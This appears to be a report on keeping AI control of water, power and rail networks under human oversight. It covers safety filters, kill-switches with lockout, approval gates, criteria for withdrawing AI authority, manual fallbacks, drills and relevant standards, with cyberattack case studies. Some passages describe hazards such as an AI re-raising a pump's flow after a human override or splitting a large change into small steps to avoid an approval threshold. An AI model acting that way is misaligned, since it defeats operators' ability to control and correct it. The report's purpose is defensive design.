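| Water treatment: sets the chlorine dose | The plant stops sending out water, and the town uses its tank for as long as it lasts | If the flow through the plant halves and the dosing pump keeps its speed, the chlorine concentration doubles | A conventional program doses in proportion to flow, and staff test the water |
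| Rail: chooses the order of trains at a junction | Signals hold the trains, though not for long in a tunnel or in extreme heat | A route stays reserved for a late train while others wait | The controller takes over with a list of train positions and the routes already set |

Hold-last-value is risky because a frozen reading looks like a steady one. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) describes a case involving conventional software, not AI. On 9 January 2019, a telecommunications line between Austria and Germany failed, and the grid operator TenneT stopped receiving measurements from four cross-border power lines. The equipment sent a reading only when the value changed, so a failed connection looked the same as a steady flow. TenneT's balancing program kept using the old readings, and its estimate of the imbalance was wrong by up to 1,000 megawatts.

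The program's main and backup readings for each line were copies of the same value. Frequency ran slightly low across continental Europe. The following evening, a routine dip at the change of the hour lowered it to 49.808 hertz, and France automatically cut about 1,700 megawatts of industrial demand. TenneT phoned its neighbours to compare readings, which appeared to match. Staff found the error only the next morning, 44 hours after it began, when they compared the program's inputs with flows measured elsewhere.

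ENTSO-E's later report, *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*, notes that a deviation like this is usually too small to threaten the grid by itself, but can do so when combined with another event. An AI system using the same readings could make the same mistake. One defence is to time-stamp every reading and reject any that is too old, which requires equipment to send readings even when nothing has changed.

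### Layers between the AI and the equipment

Operators can put several layers of protection between an AI system and the equipment it controls, such as a pump that fills a town's tank at a speed the AI chooses.

The strictest layer is read-only access, which lets the AI receive data but not send commands. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, recommends "push-based" designs, in which the operational technology sends data out and the AI has no lasting connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no such connection to use to reach the equipment. A bad recommendation can still affect the equipment if a person accepts it.

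With an approval gate, the AI prepares a command and a controller has to approve it. The designer must decide what happens if the controller doesn't answer. A pump, for example, should keep to a fixed schedule, because the controller may just be busy.

Limits on the size and speed of changes give people time to react. If the AI can change the flow by only 10 litres per second each minute, a mistaken increase of 40 litres per second takes four minutes instead of happening at once.

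Engineering rules, such as a maximum pressure, apply regardless of what the AI requests. Independent protection enforces these rules with its own sensors and equipment. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve works without software or electricity. If a software limit and a backup pressure switch rely on the same gauge, one faulty reading can make both fail. Similarly, one bad update can affect two operators that use the same supplier.

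The last layer is a stop control with its own communications path. If the stop command uses the same link as the AI's commands, a single fault could leave the AI running and the controller unable to stop it. A separate radio channel or a switch at the pump avoids this. Alternatively, the control room could send a signal every minute, and the pump's local control device could return to a fixed schedule if none arrives. But a regional radio failure would then switch every pump to its schedule at once, so the operator should vary the delay from site to site. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's provisions for water treatment plants include manual override of every treatment function and battery backup for control systems.

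The stop control should take away the AI's authority without necessarily stopping the pump. It also has to cancel any commands the AI has queued and lock the AI out until a person removes the lockout. Otherwise, a human controller might cut the flow to 60 litres per second and the AI could raise it again five minutes later.

The research firm Gartner's press release *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) recommends a "kill-switch" that only authorised operators can use. It predicts that the shutdown in its title will happen by 2028. This forecast is unverified, and Gartner gives no method, probability or past case for it and sells advice on the subject. The recommendation makes sense whether or not the forecast is right, but a kill-switch would only partly help in Gartner's own example, where a faulty model cuts off power to whole regions.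 Stopping the model would prevent further cuts but wouldn't restore power to those regions.

### The safety filter

A safety filter is a program that checks each AI instruction against fixed limits and changes it if necessary. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe the usual method, which is to apply the permitted instruction closest to the one the AI requested:

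u* = arg min |u − u_AI|² over all u in U(x)

Here u_AI is the AI's request, x is the state of the network, and U(x) is the set of instructions that the rules permit in that state.

In an invented example, a pump delivers 80 litres per second and the AI requests 120. A pressure rule caps the flow at 100, and a ramp rule lets it change by at most 10 each minute. For the first minute, the two rules together allow 70 to 90, so the filter sends the pump 90, the allowed value closest to 120. A minute later it sends 100, and the flow stays there however long the AI keeps requesting 120.

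The filter can fail to protect the pipe if its rule or sensor is wrong. Suppose corrosion has weakened the pipe so that it can safely carry only 85 litres per second. If nobody has updated the rule, the filter will still permit 90 and then 100. Or suppose the flow meter reads 20% too low. When it reads 100 litres per second, the pump is really delivering 125. In both cases the filter works as designed and its log shows no breach, so the relief valve shouldn't depend on the filter's rules or sensors.

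Checking only the present state isn't enough either. Suppose the pump is delivering 100 litres per second and the town is using 50. Under the ramp rule, the pump needs five minutes to slow to 50, and the tank gains another 7.5 cubic metres in that time (an average of 25 litres per second for 300 seconds). The filter therefore has to start slowing the pump before the tank is full.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposed a predictive safety filter for learned controllers. The filter searches for a sequence of instructions that begins as close as possible to the AI's request, respects every limit along the way, and ends in a state that a simple backup controller can keep safe. If such a sequence can start with the request itself, the request goes through unchanged. In the example, the filter would begin to slow the pump while the tank still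 had at least 7.5 cubic metres of space.

A control barrier function is usually quicker to calculate. One simple version requires

b(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × b(now)

where b is the remaining margin, here the empty space in the tank, and γ is the share of it that the network may use up in one step. The pump adds a net 3 cubic metres a minute. With γ at 10% and one-minute steps, the filter permits this only while the tank has at least 30 cubic metres of space. With γ at 20%, the figure is 15, which is still enough to slow the pump within the ramp rule. The more cautious setting therefore slows the pump earlier than necessary and may waste cheap electricity.

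Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that fixed, hand-tuned settings often make filters too cautious. They train the controller and the settings together, which removes the need for a separate filter, and report reliable results in simulation. For an infrastructure operator, though, a separate filter may be worth some lost efficiency because engineers can test it without the AI.

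Filters also need a fallback for when every possible instruction would break a limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small differences between the model and the real system can make a predictive filter fail. If the town's water use suddenly fell to 20 litres per second with only 7.5 cubic metres of space left, the tank would overflow even if the pump slowed as fast as the ramp rule allows. The researchers add a second calculation that steers the system back towards safety. It always has an answer because it penalises breaches instead of forbidding them. An engineer still has to decide which limit may be breached. Here it should probably be the limit on the tank level, because an overflow wastes water, while stopping the pump abruptly could burst a main.

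### Giving, withdrawing and restoring authority

Before an AI system controls anything, the operator can run it beside the existing system. The AI calculates instructions but doesn't send them, and staff compare them with what the controllers did. CISA and its partners recommend testing on separate equipment first.

A trial has to be long to reveal rare errors. If the AI makes no serious error in n independent instructions, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 instructions without a serious error. At one every five minutes, or 288 a day, this takes 104 days. That estimate is optimistic, because consecutive instructions are similar rather than independent, and 104 days may not include a drought or a hard winter. The trial also can't show how the network would respond to the AI's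 instructions, since nobody carries them out.

The operator can then increase the AI's authority in stages, from recommending actions, to acting after approval, to acting within narrow limits unless stopped. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early example from a deployed machine-learning system. From 2016, an AI system built by Google and its laboratory DeepMind recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres, and staff carried them out. By 2018, it was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the AI discarded any action in which it had low confidence. The local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

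Staff could turn off AI control at any time, and conventional rules would take over without a sudden change in settings. Google accepted smaller savings at first by keeping the AI within narrow limits, which it planned to widen later. The company reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the safety mechanisms activated or staff took over, which is what another operator would most need to know. Data centres also have one owner and staff on site, unlike a regional water network.

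The operator should set the criteria for withdrawing authority before the AI starts work, because it is harder to agree on them during an emergency. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a forum post, treats explicit triggers as one mark of a real fallback. For the pump, authority could end automatically if:

- a reading is more than two minutes old
- two independent gauges differ by more than 5%
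- the filter changes more than a tenth of the AI's requests in an hour
- the network is in a condition that the trial didn't cover, such as a main being out of service.

The third criterion can reveal a problem before any harm occurs. For example, a filter that normally changes 2% of requests and now changes 20% may be compensating for model drift or a faulty sensor.

Returning the AI to service should be slower than removing it. If the AI regained control automatically whenever the gauges agreed again, a loose connection could switch control back and forth. Illinois takes a similar approach to conventional water-treatment equipment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 604.125 Automatic Equipment* allows equipment to shut down a process automatically, provided that staff restart it manually. Plants that treat only groundwater may restart a process automatically if it is not exposed to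 contamination.

After an override, staff should find the cause, correct it and run the AI without letting it control equipment until its instructions make sense again. A named person should then approve giving it back control. The AI has to start from the pump's current setting, not the one it last requested, and from an up-to-date list of any valves crews moved while it was off.

### Which decisions should people approve?

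Agencies from seven countries, including CISA, organise their December 2025 guidance around four principles: operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators can also apply it to conventional automation.

The agencies hold people ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning that equipment doesn't harm people or property. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. If AI changes control logic directly, operators should add points at which a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the system's state triggers a person to step in.

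The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set the thresholds for reverting, and should add AI failures to their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. They should also negotiate with suppliers for control over switching off AI features built into their products.

The agencies' advice is sound, but it is voluntary and general. They leave the thresholds to each operator. They warn that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice, but don't say how much time a person needs at each intervention point. An operator could therefore add the recommended approval step and still give the controller too little time to use it.

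Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, are more specific about which tasks need a person. They assign four modes of oversight:

| Mode | The person's role | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approves each action first | Restoring or reconfiguring service |
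| Human in command | Sets goals and limits | Crises and disaster recovery |

Sharma and Pursiainen accept AI control without a person where people would be too slow, if the design itself ensures safety. CISA and its partners offer less guidance on such cases. But Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme is a conceptual argument that nobody has tested in the field, and the type of task is only a rough guide to the consequences. Restoration, for example, includes both closing a tie switch to reconnect a few streets and energising a line on which a crew may be working. Conventional software already closes tie switches in under a minute without approval, but energising the line needs confirmation from the site. Predictive maintenance is rarely urgent, so requiring approval for each work order would do little harm.

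The "human in command" mode is also questionable. In a crisis, it lets AI act within limits that people have set, but Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI copes badly with unfamiliar events. A controller may also want to approve individual actions, and the researchers allow operators to combine modes.

The main objections to approval gates are that they take time and that people start approving everything. Google's experience supports the first objection, because its staff found that carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of a related danger, an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

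The objection is strongest against requiring approval for every action. If a controller spends two minutes checking each of the pump's 288 daily instructions, the checks take 9.6 hours a day, and few people would do them carefully for long. If only six instructions a day could cause serious harm, checking each of those for ten minutes would take one hour and give each five times as much attention. This is a good reason to require approval only for high-consequence actions. TechTarget's *Balancing automation with human oversight in AI data centers* similarly advises human approval for high-impact or irreversible actions.

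Selective gates depend on classifying actions correctly. A fixed rule should do the classifying, because an AI that is wrong about an action may also be wrong about how dangerous it is. The rule also has to count small steps together. If any increase above 20 litres per second needs approval, the AI could raise the flow by 40 litres per second in four steps of 10 without asking. A limit on the total change in an hour would prevent this.

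Some actions, such as disconnecting a short circuit, can't wait for approval, so people can only approve the settings in advance. People should also approve any change to a limit on what the system can do, because raising a pump's pressure limit once affects every later instruction to that pump.

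## What must remain usable when the AI is unavailable or wrong?

When an operator takes authority away from an AI system, the work it was doing still has to be done. The operator therefore needs a fallback, a way to run the network without the AI, possibly at reduced performance. The first fallback is often conventional software, which might return a pump to a fixed schedule when the AI stops. If that software has also failed or can't handle the situation, the operator needs manual dispatch, where people assign generation, flows, vehicles or crews using their own judgement and written procedures.

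How hard it is to work without the AI depends on what else has failed. If only the AI has stopped, controllers still have their screens and remote controls. If a cyberattack or a telecommunications fault has also disabled the SCADA system, they can neither see the network nor operate it from the control room.

An AI system that is wrong can be harder to replace than one that is unavailable, because its earlier decisions may still be in the maintenance schedule, the crews' job lists and the pump settings. Staff have to check all of these before relying on them. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert about a 2015 attack, advises operators to make plans that assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The advice concerned conventional control systems, but it applies equally well to a faulty AI system.

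### What manual dispatch needs

| Need | Electricity | Water | Freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current maps | Diagrams of every line and switch | Plans of mains, valves and pressure zones | Track and yard plans, with a list of what is where |
| Local controls | Breakers that staff can operate at the substation | Pump switches, and valves with handwheels | Points, cranes and gates that staff can work on site |
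| Voice communications | Links to substations, power stations and neighbouring grids | Radio to plant and field staff | Radio to drivers, and phone numbers for shippers |
| Printed procedures | Switching and restoration plans | Dosing tables, and steps for restarting pumps | Loading rules, and forms for dangerous goods |
| Qualified people | Controllers and switching staff | Licensed plant operators | Dispatchers, and drivers who know the route |
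| Spare parts | Relays, batteries and communications units | Pumps, chemicals and test kits | Radios, labels and spare vehicles |
| Authority | To disconnect customers and hire crews | To restrict supply and buy in tankered water | To refuse cargo and hire vehicles |

Controllers' authority to act without approval is easy to overlook. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's controllers had only 24 minutes to shed load, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the network. A controller who first has to find a manager to approve this may run out of time.

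FERC, the federal regulator of the US transmission grid, and NERC asked eight utilities how they would restore power after a blackout if they had also lost SCADA or their energy management systems (FERC, 2017). All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, though more slowly and with more people. This is weaker evidence than a test because the study team relied on documents and discussions. The utilities were also volunteers that the team regarded as competent, and the missing tools were conventional software, not AI.

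Without SCADA, people have to speak to each other to get every measurement and carry out every command. The utilities all worried that mobile phone networks would be overloaded in a large emergency. Some also had doubts about satellite phones, because many other people would be using them and the delay makes conversation difficult. The utilities that run their own networks kept backup radio systems, which they own and maintain, to contact field staff.

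The control room also needs a way to use what people report. All eight utilities mark up paper diagrams, and some assign a "pinner" who uses coloured pins to show which lines are live. Substation meters usually show amperes, while control rooms work in megawatts, so staff keep conversion tables. On a 110-kilovolt line, 500 amperes is about 95 megawatts if all the power does useful work.

People at substations generally work 12-hour shifts, or up to 16 hours in an emergency. The buildings often have one or two camp beds but not enough food, water or toilet facilities for a long stay. Nearby hotels may have no power. One utility had arranged helicopters in case its staff couldn't reach the substations by road.

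Backup power may be the tightest limit. The utilities' substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight utilities estimated that full restoration could take more than a day. Some had therefore installed generators at the substations they would need first. One utility warned that even a priority fuel contract may not help in a blackout, because the supplier needs electricity to pump fuel into its delivery trucks and perhaps to open the garage doors.

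Paper works best early in a restoration, when the live network is small. Engineers can type readings from the field into an offline model of the grid, but one utility hoped, at best, to update its model every several hours. Conditions change too quickly for this as controllers join islands. Several utilities said they might leave the islands separate until SCADA returned, or until they knew that a cyberattack was over, so that one mistake couldn't black out everything they had restored.

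### How long can a fallback last?

In an invented example, an AI system assigns a utility's repair and switching jobs, and 35 new jobs arrive every hour. When the AI fails, five dispatchers working on paper can assign 20 an hour. The backlog grows by 15 an hour and reaches 120 after eight hours. The AI then returns and can assign 60 an hour, but new jobs are still arriving, so the backlog shrinks by only 25 an hour. It takes another 4.8 hours to clear, which means jobs are delayed for almost 13 hours in total.

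Let a be the number of jobs arriving per hour, m the number that staff can assign manually, c the number that the system can assign once it recovers, and B the largest backlog that the operator can tolerate. Then

longest fallback = B / (a − m)

recovery time after that = B / (c − a)

If the utility can tolerate a backlog of 150 jobs, it can work manually for 10 hours and then needs six hours to recover. The table shows how it could work manually for longer.

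| Change | Growth in backlog per hour | Time to reach 150 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 hours |
| Two more dispatchers, at four jobs an hour each | 7 | About 21 hours |
| Postpone 10 routine jobs an hour | 5 | 30 hours |
| Both | None | Never |

Postponing jobs helps more than adding two dispatchers, and the utility can do it immediately. But after a day there is a backlog of 240 jobs, and some of that neglected maintenance will eventually cause new failures.

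The order of work matters as much as the total. If dispatchers assign jobs in order of arrival, a job that arrives after eight hours waits six hours behind 120 others, even if it is a live wire across a road. If five of the 35 hourly jobs are urgent and dispatchers always assign those first, the urgent jobs hardly wait at all. That leaves capacity for 15 of the 30 routine jobs that arrive each hour.

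The formula covers only the backlog, but staff, batteries or stored water may run out sooner. Keeping five dispatchers on duty around the clock takes 10 qualified people a day on 12-hour shifts, even if nobody is off sick. If the substation radios run on batteries that last eight hours, the fallback lasts eight hours, even if the backlog would allow 10. A water company may also be limited by how much water its tanks hold. The operator should work out each limit separately and plan around the shortest.

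### Four real fallbacks

No well-documented case shows a large operator falling back on manual work because its AI failed. The nearest evidence comes from four cyberattacks on conventional computer systems.

| Case | Duration of manual work | Output kept | Staffing | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Months, though power returned within 3 to 6 hours | Service restored, under constrained operation | Field staff at substations, number not reported | Remote control, communications units and trusted networks |
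| Maersk, 2017 | 10 days | About 80% of work volume | Not reported | Its IT systems worldwide |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | More than three weeks | 50% in one unit after two days, near normal in most other businesses | All available staff, around the clock | PCs and servers across the company |
| Arkansas City, 2024 | Not reported | No reported disruption | Not reported | The plant's control systems, by one account |

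On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how controllers watched the cursors move across their screens and couldn't log back in because the attackers had changed the passwords.

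The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They wiped computers, ruined the units that carried commands to substations, cut the backup power at one control centre and flooded a company's phone lines with calls. That company asked its customers not to phone to report outages.

After the cyber attack on the Ukrainian power grid, field staff went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that all service was back within three to six hours, but that utilities that depend more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks this way. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) reports that one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours. It must therefore have had staff near many of them. A company that had cut its field staff because remote control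 made them unnecessary would have taken longer to restore power.

Restoring power took up only a short part of the recovery. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their networks. An operator that plans only for the first night will run out of rested staff long before a recovery of that length is over.

The NotPetya malware spread through the shipping company Maersk's computers in June 2017. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that Maersk had worked manually for 10 days with "no IT" while staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs (iTnews, *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*). He estimated that employees handled 80% of the usual volume, according to SecurityWeek, when a large Maersk ship was docking somewhere every 15 minutes. The attack still cost the company $250 million to $300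 million.

The 80% is impressive, but it is the chairman's own figure, and the average could include ports where almost nothing moved. If the missing 20% was delayed rather than lost, 10 days of manual work left a backlog of two normal days' work. A company that could then run at 10% above its normal rate would need 20 days to clear it.

The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro switched to manual operation "as far as possible" on 19 March 2019, the day of a cyber attack (Meyer, 2019, *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’*). Two days later, one unit was running at half its capacity (Solsvik, 2019, *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack*).

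Hydro says that four of its five business areas, including energy, produced close to normal using labour-intensive manual procedures. The fifth, which makes extruded aluminium products, had the most trouble. In early April its main extrusion plants were averaging 85% of output, while the part that makes building systems had reached only about 60%, according to Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant*. On 12 April Hydro said the whole business area was at 85–90%, with workarounds that still differed from plant to plant.

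One likely reason for the difference is the variety of the work. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its staff can continue without new instructions. A plant that cuts products to order needs to know what each customer wants, and that information was on the computers. Similarly, losing an AI system that fine-tunes a steady process might do little harm, while losing one that holds thousands of individual job assignments could stop work.

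Arkansas City, Kansas, which has about 12,000 people, switched its water treatment plant to manual operation on 22 September 2024. The city manager said the water was safe and service had not been disrupted, according to WaterWorld's *Arkansas City water treatment facility faces cybersecurity incident* (2024). *Incident Awareness* (2024), from WaterISAC, the water sector's security information centre, describes the switch as a precaution against suspected ransomware. But Mondaq's *Hackers attack water treatment plant in Arkansas City prompting federal investigation* (2024) reports the same city manager as saying that the attack had disabled the control systems, which would have left the plant little choice but to switch.

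Manual operation is easier here than in the other three cases because operators at a single plant can walk to the pumps and test the water themselves. The case shows that a small water plant can still be run manually, but it is poor evidence of how long the staff could have continued, since neither the length of the manual operation nor the number of people involved is public.

These are severe tests, because all four organisations lost more than an AI failure alone would take away. But their staff had recently done the same work with ordinary software and understood how it fitted together, an advantage that an operator using AI may not keep. If an AI system had been making the assignments for ten years, fewer people would know how to make them.

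### How the ability decays

Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies to individuals, but an organisation can also lose its ability to dispatch manually as experienced people leave. It rarely loses that ability through a single decision. Suppose the utility in the example has 12 people who can dispatch on paper, two retire each year, and their replacements learn only the AI system. After four years four are left, two on each 12-hour shift, and the normal running of the network would not reveal the change. When they have to dispatch on paper, the two on shift can assign eight jobs an hour instead of 20, so the backlog grows by 27 an hour and reaches 150 in less than six hours.

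Local controls disappear in a similar way. A company refurbishing a pumping station may replace a panel of switches with a touchscreen, which is cheaper and easier to read. But if the touchscreen depends on the same network as the control room, both can fail at once. CISA reports that the attackers in Ukraine wiped screens built into substation control units in at least one instance. An old valve that still has its handwheel may have seized because nobody has turned it for years.

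Drawings go out of date whenever someone changes the network. Printed copies are the most likely to stay that way, because staff update the electronic version first and may never notice that the two differ. After an earlier review of restoration plans, FERC and NERC recommended clarifying which changes to a grid oblige a utility to update its plan. A sensible rule is to treat a change as unfinished until the new drawing is in the control room, at the site and in the crews' vehicles. Some utilities in the 2017 study kept current paper diagrams at the substations they would restore first, and one had its field staff carry the restoration procedures in their vehicles at all times.

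AI adds another way for the manual fallback to deteriorate. If a model learns to allow for a faulty valve or a wrongly recorded switch, staff may never need to know about the fault. When a dispatcher takes over and works from the official drawing, they would then make a mistake that the AI had been avoiding.

### Drills without the AI

A drill is the only practical way to find out whether the fallback still works. After malware wiped computers in Ukraine in early 2022, CISA told US operators to test their manual controls in case their networks became unavailable or untrusted, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA warns ICS, OT operators in wake of WhisperGate malware attacks*.

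The safest place to start testing is a simulator. FERC suggests switching off the simulator's remote control and monitoring. Controllers then give instructions by voice, and training staff enter each switching step to see whether it would have worked. To test a fallback for the AI, trainers would also remove the AI's forecasts, job lists and recommended plans, including any that staff have copied into other programs.

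A more demanding drill could use real work. For one shift, dispatchers assign actual jobs on paper while the AI runs in the background without sending instructions. A supervisor compares the two plans and stops anything dangerous. The operator should measure at least:

- how long it takes to assign the first job
- how many jobs an hour staff assign, and how many they have to redo
- which drawings, passwords and phone numbers are wrong
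- whether the night shift does as well as the day shift.

These results replace the guesses in the capacity formula. If staff have to redo one job in ten, a rate of 20 jobs an hour is effectively 18, and the utility reaches its backlog limit in under nine hours instead of ten. A two-hour drill can't show how well tired staff perform on the third night, so the operator should allow some margin.

The few utilities in the 2017 study that had practised restoring power without SCADA found problems that a written plan wouldn't reveal. They concluded that staff sent to remote sites would need security escorts, and that people who don't normally take substation readings would need refresher training. They also improved their meter-reading forms after filling them in. One utility had made a library of training videos to teach staff the layout of substations where they don't usually work.

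Standards require some of this practice. NERC's standard on the loss of a control centre gives a grid operator two hours to get its backup arrangements fully working, and requires a yearly test in which the backup runs for at least two hours. A separate standard requires regional coordinators to hold two restoration drills or simulations a year. The European Union's code on emergencies and restoration requires a transmission operator to have a backup control room in a different place, with at least 24 hours of backup power, and allows up to three hours for the move to it.

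An operator can meet such requirements and still be unprepared to work without its software. Most of the utilities in FERC's study had practised losing SCADA during normal operation, but never in a restoration drill. A backup control centre mainly protects against losing the building. If it runs the same AI model on the same data, it will give staff the same wrong answers. More recent guidance deals with losing the software itself. NERC's *RSTC Agenda September 11 2024* (2024) lists a reference document on the risks of losing energy management functions for a committee's approval, but a reference document doesn't require anyone to hold a drill.

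### How mutual aid works

When an operator's own people aren't enough, it can ask for mutual aid. Among US electricity companies, the process usually has five steps:

1. **Request.** The host, the company that needs help, says how many crews it wants, with what skills and for how long.
2. **Matching.** A regional group compares the requests with what other members can spare, taking account of travel time.
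3. **Safety briefing.** Visiting crews learn about local voltages, equipment and hazards before they start work.
4. **Command.** The visitors remain employees of their own company and normally follow its safety rules, but they use the host's procedures for switching and tagging. Two sets of tagging rules on one line could kill someone.
5. **Payment.** The host reimburses the visitors' costs, including their travel. Agreeing on this beforehand means that nobody has to negotiate a contract during a storm.

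US water utilities have similar arrangements through Water and Wastewater Agency Response Networks (WARNs), which are agreements between utilities within a state. Members can usually request help without a government emergency declaration, and responding is voluntary. They lend different resources, such as generators, pumps, pipe-repair crews and licensed plant operators. If a small plant has to run manually for weeks, a licensed operator from another town may be the most useful loan, because the plant may have only a few of its own.

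Recovering from a cyberattack takes different skills from repairing storm damage. SANS and E-ISAC recommended that utilities prepare to call on one another, contractors and suppliers after a large attack. They also advised companies to consider how many spare control and communications devices they need, and to borrow from trusted peers if necessary. The US electricity industry has a cyber mutual assistance programme for this purpose. Unlike storm crews, the visiting staff see the host's weaknesses, so participants sign a confidentiality agreement before any emergency.

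Railways can divert trains onto each other's track when a line closes. On 12 August 2017, tunnelling beneath the Rhine Valley line at Rastatt in Germany caused the ground to sink and bent the rails. Neither AI nor software was at fault. The line, one of Europe's main freight routes, had been carrying up to about 200 freight trains a day and stayed closed until 2 October. Other routes existed in Germany and France, but many trains couldn't use them. Some lines had no overhead wires for electric locomotives or were closed for engineering work, and German drivers generally lacked the language and route knowledge to drive in France.

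European infrastructure managers responded with a joint handbook on international contingency management, mainly for closures they expect to last more than three days. Railways prepare diversion routes in advance, listing the kinds of train each can take, and one manager leads the response. These plans can also help test an AI system that reroutes freight. A program with only a track map would have found many routes around Rastatt, but most would have been unusable without the right driver and locomotive.

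### Where mutual aid runs out

An agreement to share repair crews within one region is least useful when a disaster exhausts that region's crews. On 24 January 2025, Storm Éowyn cut off about 768,000 customers in the Republic of Ireland and about 285,000 in Northern Ireland, and caused widespread outages in Scotland. The nearest companies were busy with their own repairs, so crews had to come from elsewhere in Britain and from mainland Europe. Some customers waited about two weeks for power. Companies may also hold crews back before a storm because they don't yet know where it will hit, which delays help for those who need it most.

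A fault in a shared supplier's product, like the CrowdStrike update, can leave mutual-aid partners unable to help each other, however far apart they are. There won't be enough of the supplier's engineers to help everyone at once, and the supplier will probably serve its largest customers first unless the contracts set a different order. A utility should know which of its mutual-aid partners use the same product, and have an agreement with at least one partner that doesn't.

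Incompatible equipment can make outside help useless. A borrowed pump may not fit the host's pipes, and an electric locomotive may not work on another country's voltage. A technician who can rebuild one manufacturer's controllers may have no experience with another's. Operators can find most of these problems in advance with little effort by exchanging equipment lists and testing a few connections.

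**Visiting crews who can't use the host's software** are a newer difficulty. Suppose the utility in the capacity example has 40 crews and each job takes a crew two hours. The crews can finish 20 jobs an hour, which is as many as the dispatchers can assign on paper. If the utility borrows another 60 crews, they could finish 30 more jobs an hour, but the dispatchers can still assign only 20, so the extra crews have no work. Even if the AI comes back, it may send jobs only to registered tablets, and the visitors don't have accounts.

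The remedy is to assign areas instead of individual jobs. The utility divides the visitors into six teams of 10 crews and gives each team a district, a paper map, a list of known damage and a local employee who knows the roads. Each team decides its own order of work, so the dispatchers make six large assignments and go back to directing their own crews. Together the crews can finish 50 jobs an hour, which is more than the 35 arriving. The control room still has to approve every switching operation and keep the record of tags, so it needs a radio channel that all six teams can use. It also needs someone to enter the visitors' completed jobs into the AI system before the AI resumes control. Otherwise, the AI will send crews to lines already repaired or plan switching around damage that no longer exists.

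## What do laws and operating standards require?

Most mutual aid is voluntary, but the law sometimes compels it. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires a company that operates part of the North American transmission grid to help another in its region on request, if it can and if the other company has already taken comparable emergency steps. NERC writes this and other reliability standards, and FERC makes them binding in the United States. They were designed before AI reached control rooms and regulate companies and people whatever software they use. The European Union has passed a law specifically about AI, but its main duties for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027.

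### Certified people and binding instructions

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires anyone in a real-time position with control of the bulk electric system to hold a NERC certificate. This system broadly means power stations and lines operating at 100 kilovolts or more. An AI system can't hold a certificate, so it can't fill one of these positions. But the standard doesn't specify how much of the work the certified person has to do, so a company could comply by putting a certified controller in front of a screen while software made nearly all the decisions.

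The closest thing to a rule on supervising AI is one for trainees. When NERC (2010) revised the standard, the drafting team explained that a certified person must directly supervise an uncertified one working at the same operating position, and keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the work. Applied to AI by analogy, this would rule out leaving the software unattended. The supervisor might still miss its mistakes, because software, unlike a trainee, may enter commands faster than a person can follow.

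The standards also require a transmission company to keep its area reliable, either by acting itself or by issuing Operating Instructions. Power stations and local distribution companies must follow these instructions unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. NERC set out these exceptions in an earlier version of the standard and proposed the same ones for instructions from reliability coordinators, which oversee whole regions. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved the revised standards.

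A software recommendation is not one of the exceptions. Suppose a controller tells a power station to cut its output from 300 megawatts to 200, and the station's AI recommends staying at 300 because prices are about to rise. The station must still cut its output. If the AI instead warned that the change would crack a turbine shaft, the owner might rely on the equipment exception, but would have to judge whether the warning was good enough to justify refusing.

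NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a plan on a controller's screen is not an Operating Instruction until the controller issues it. If an AI system sent the same command directly to a power station, the duty to obey Operating Instructions would arguably not apply, although a contract or market rule might still require the station to follow the command.

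The transmission standard also requires companies to give controllers the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their own monitoring and analysis tools. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted servers without checking with the control room that the alarms worked. If an AI assistant counts as an analysis tool, computer staff can't take it down for maintenance during a storm without the controller's agreement.

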